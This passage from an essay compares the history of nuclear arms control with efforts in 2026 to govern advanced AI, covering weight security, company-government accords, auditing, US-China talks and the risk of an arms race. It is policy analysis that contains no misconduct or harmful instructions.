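Weights are therefore closer to finished warheads than to blueprints. Governments have guarded warheads well, and nobody is known to have stolen one. But guards can detect a missing warhead by counting, and that check fails for weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Some AI companies also publish their weights for anyone to download. The nuclear record supports strict security for the weights a company keeps private, but it offers no method for recovering those already released, because no government ever released a weapon that the public could copy.

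### Companies and governments

States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies now lead in AI. This makes one kind of control easier, because a government can regulate a company on its own territory without a rival's permission. The American Atomic Energy Act, which became law in August 1946, put the country's nuclear work under a civilian commission while talks on international control were failing.

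Zaidi and Dafoe think arguing about domestic and international control at the same time weakened the effort to establish international control. Republicans who favoured a strong military role at home also sided with the military against international control, and the scientists spent much of their energy on the domestic law. Supporters of AI treaties could face the same problem if legislators are also arguing over national rules.

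The later history is less encouraging for regulators. Once there was a market for nuclear technology, suppliers relaxed their conditions of sale to win customers, and tightened them only after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The market for AI is already much larger than the market for nuclear power was then, so companies and governments would lose more money by accepting limits.

### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

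Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article adds that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has hard lines between peaceful and military use. Both claims oversimplify the nuclear case. Japan could build a bomb but has chosen not to, which puts it between having and not having one, and India made its nuclear explosive material in a research reactor.

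Even so, a government could have nuclear electricity and give up the bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, there are only nine nuclear-armed states mainly because most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided not to build a bomb. That choice is much harder to make about AI, because a model that can repair a bank's software can also help attack software in another country. Governments want this dangerous ability for ordinary reasons, so the restraint that did most to limit the bomb's spread is the part of its history least likely to be repeated with AI.

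Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more warheads add little to its security, but they see no obvious point at which AI stops giving a country further advantages. If they are right, a ceiling on AI will be harder for governments to accept than a ceiling on missiles was for the superpowers.

### Bomb tests and unseen models

The Americans detected the Soviet test within days, but a company can train a model and use it internally for months without outsiders knowing what it can do. This difference matters less than it seems, because detecting a test comes too late to stop a country from building a bomb. IAEA inspectors therefore concentrate on nuclear material before anyone can put it in a weapon.

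The equivalent for AI would be inspection of data centres and companies. Another essay in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies rather than wait for new monitoring technology. This would raise the same difficulty as in 1946, because auditors who saw enough to confirm a slowdown would probably also see methods that a rival would like to copy. METR's work inside Anthropic showed that a company may give outsiders access, but METR was invited and came from the same country.

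### Warnings from inside, 1945 and 2026

James Franck took his committee's report to Washington in June 1945 but did not get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton left it at the War Department and observed in a covering note that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save. Historians doubt that Stimson read the report. A few days later the government's scientific advisers, including Compton, wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

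In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems build better ones. Reports at the letter's launch counted just over 1,100 signatures, while the Washington Free Beacon wrote that thousands had signed. That September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

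Like the Franck committee, these people were warning about a technology they were helping to build, but they were far better placed to influence it. The committee's seven members had no say over the bomb, and the public first read their report eleven months later, in censored form. Amodei runs Anthropic, which he could slow down himself, and he addressed the public directly. He also had commercial interests that the committee lacked, since a general slowdown could cost Anthropic money or protect it from competitors who are catching up.

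The letter is also harder to check than the Franck Report, which estimated how many years other countries would need to catch up. The letter's signatories mainly asked for preparation, and they could be right to ask for it even if the automated development they expect arrives late.

The atomic scientists became influential after the war, but they were often unprepared for politics. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the scientists had no effective answer to the spy scandal of February 1946 or to Baruch's appointment the next month. The diplomat George Kennan compared the political innocence of scientists he had met to that of six-year-olds, and Truman called Robert Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn how politics works and find allies early. A major theft of AI models could damage today's campaign for international control of AI, as the spy scandal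 damaged the atomic scientists' campaign.

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2025 he and his co-authors had written that voluntary industry pauses could not change the race between states.

### What governments did in 2026

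President Trump did not accept the case for slowing down. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his administration chose to work with the companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

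The companies promised outside auditors, independent committees to oversee the work, and internal controls to monitor what their AI can do. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement morally binding. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Curi wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that the force would have to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

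At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

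The consultants of 1946 rejected a system that depended on each government's good faith, but the accord depends on the good faith of the companies, which will choose and pay their own auditors. The risk is smaller than it was with the Soviet Union, since the American government can inspect its own companies and regulate them by law. But it has not yet done so through the accord, and the commitments do not limit how powerful a model a company may build.

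The United States and China also began to talk. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control. Over the next two days, the governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. This is the closest either government has come to what the letter asked for.

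When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

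The AI incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a war, but that one did not limit either side's weapons. The two governments behind the AI channel set it up without waiting for a crisis on that scale, but they have not agreed to slow their AI development.

### Does the comparison encourage a race?

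Some critics think comparing AI with the bomb does harm. Afina and Lewis wrote that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation, and Horowitz and Kahn complain that it puts too much emphasis on weapons. A leader who thinks of AI as a bomb may believe that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else, and so may see any delay as a defeat. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Hendrycks and colleagues want to discourage bids for dominance, but they too write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

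The atomic record gives critics some reason to worry. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort, although Germany never came close to building one. A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can therefore start a race.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that companies and governments have other reasons to compete over AI. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules unless they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which is a commercial argument. The history of the bomb also contains some of the best evidence against racing. The American monopoly lasted four years, did not make Stalin more cooperative, and ended with each country building weapons that could destroy the other. Politicians who know only that the Americans got the bomb first will miss this, but that is a reason to tell more of the history.

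Nobody seems to have measured whether the comparison makes officials more eager to race. Trump's remark shows he thinks of AI as a contest, but he could easily have got that idea from trade or from AI companies.
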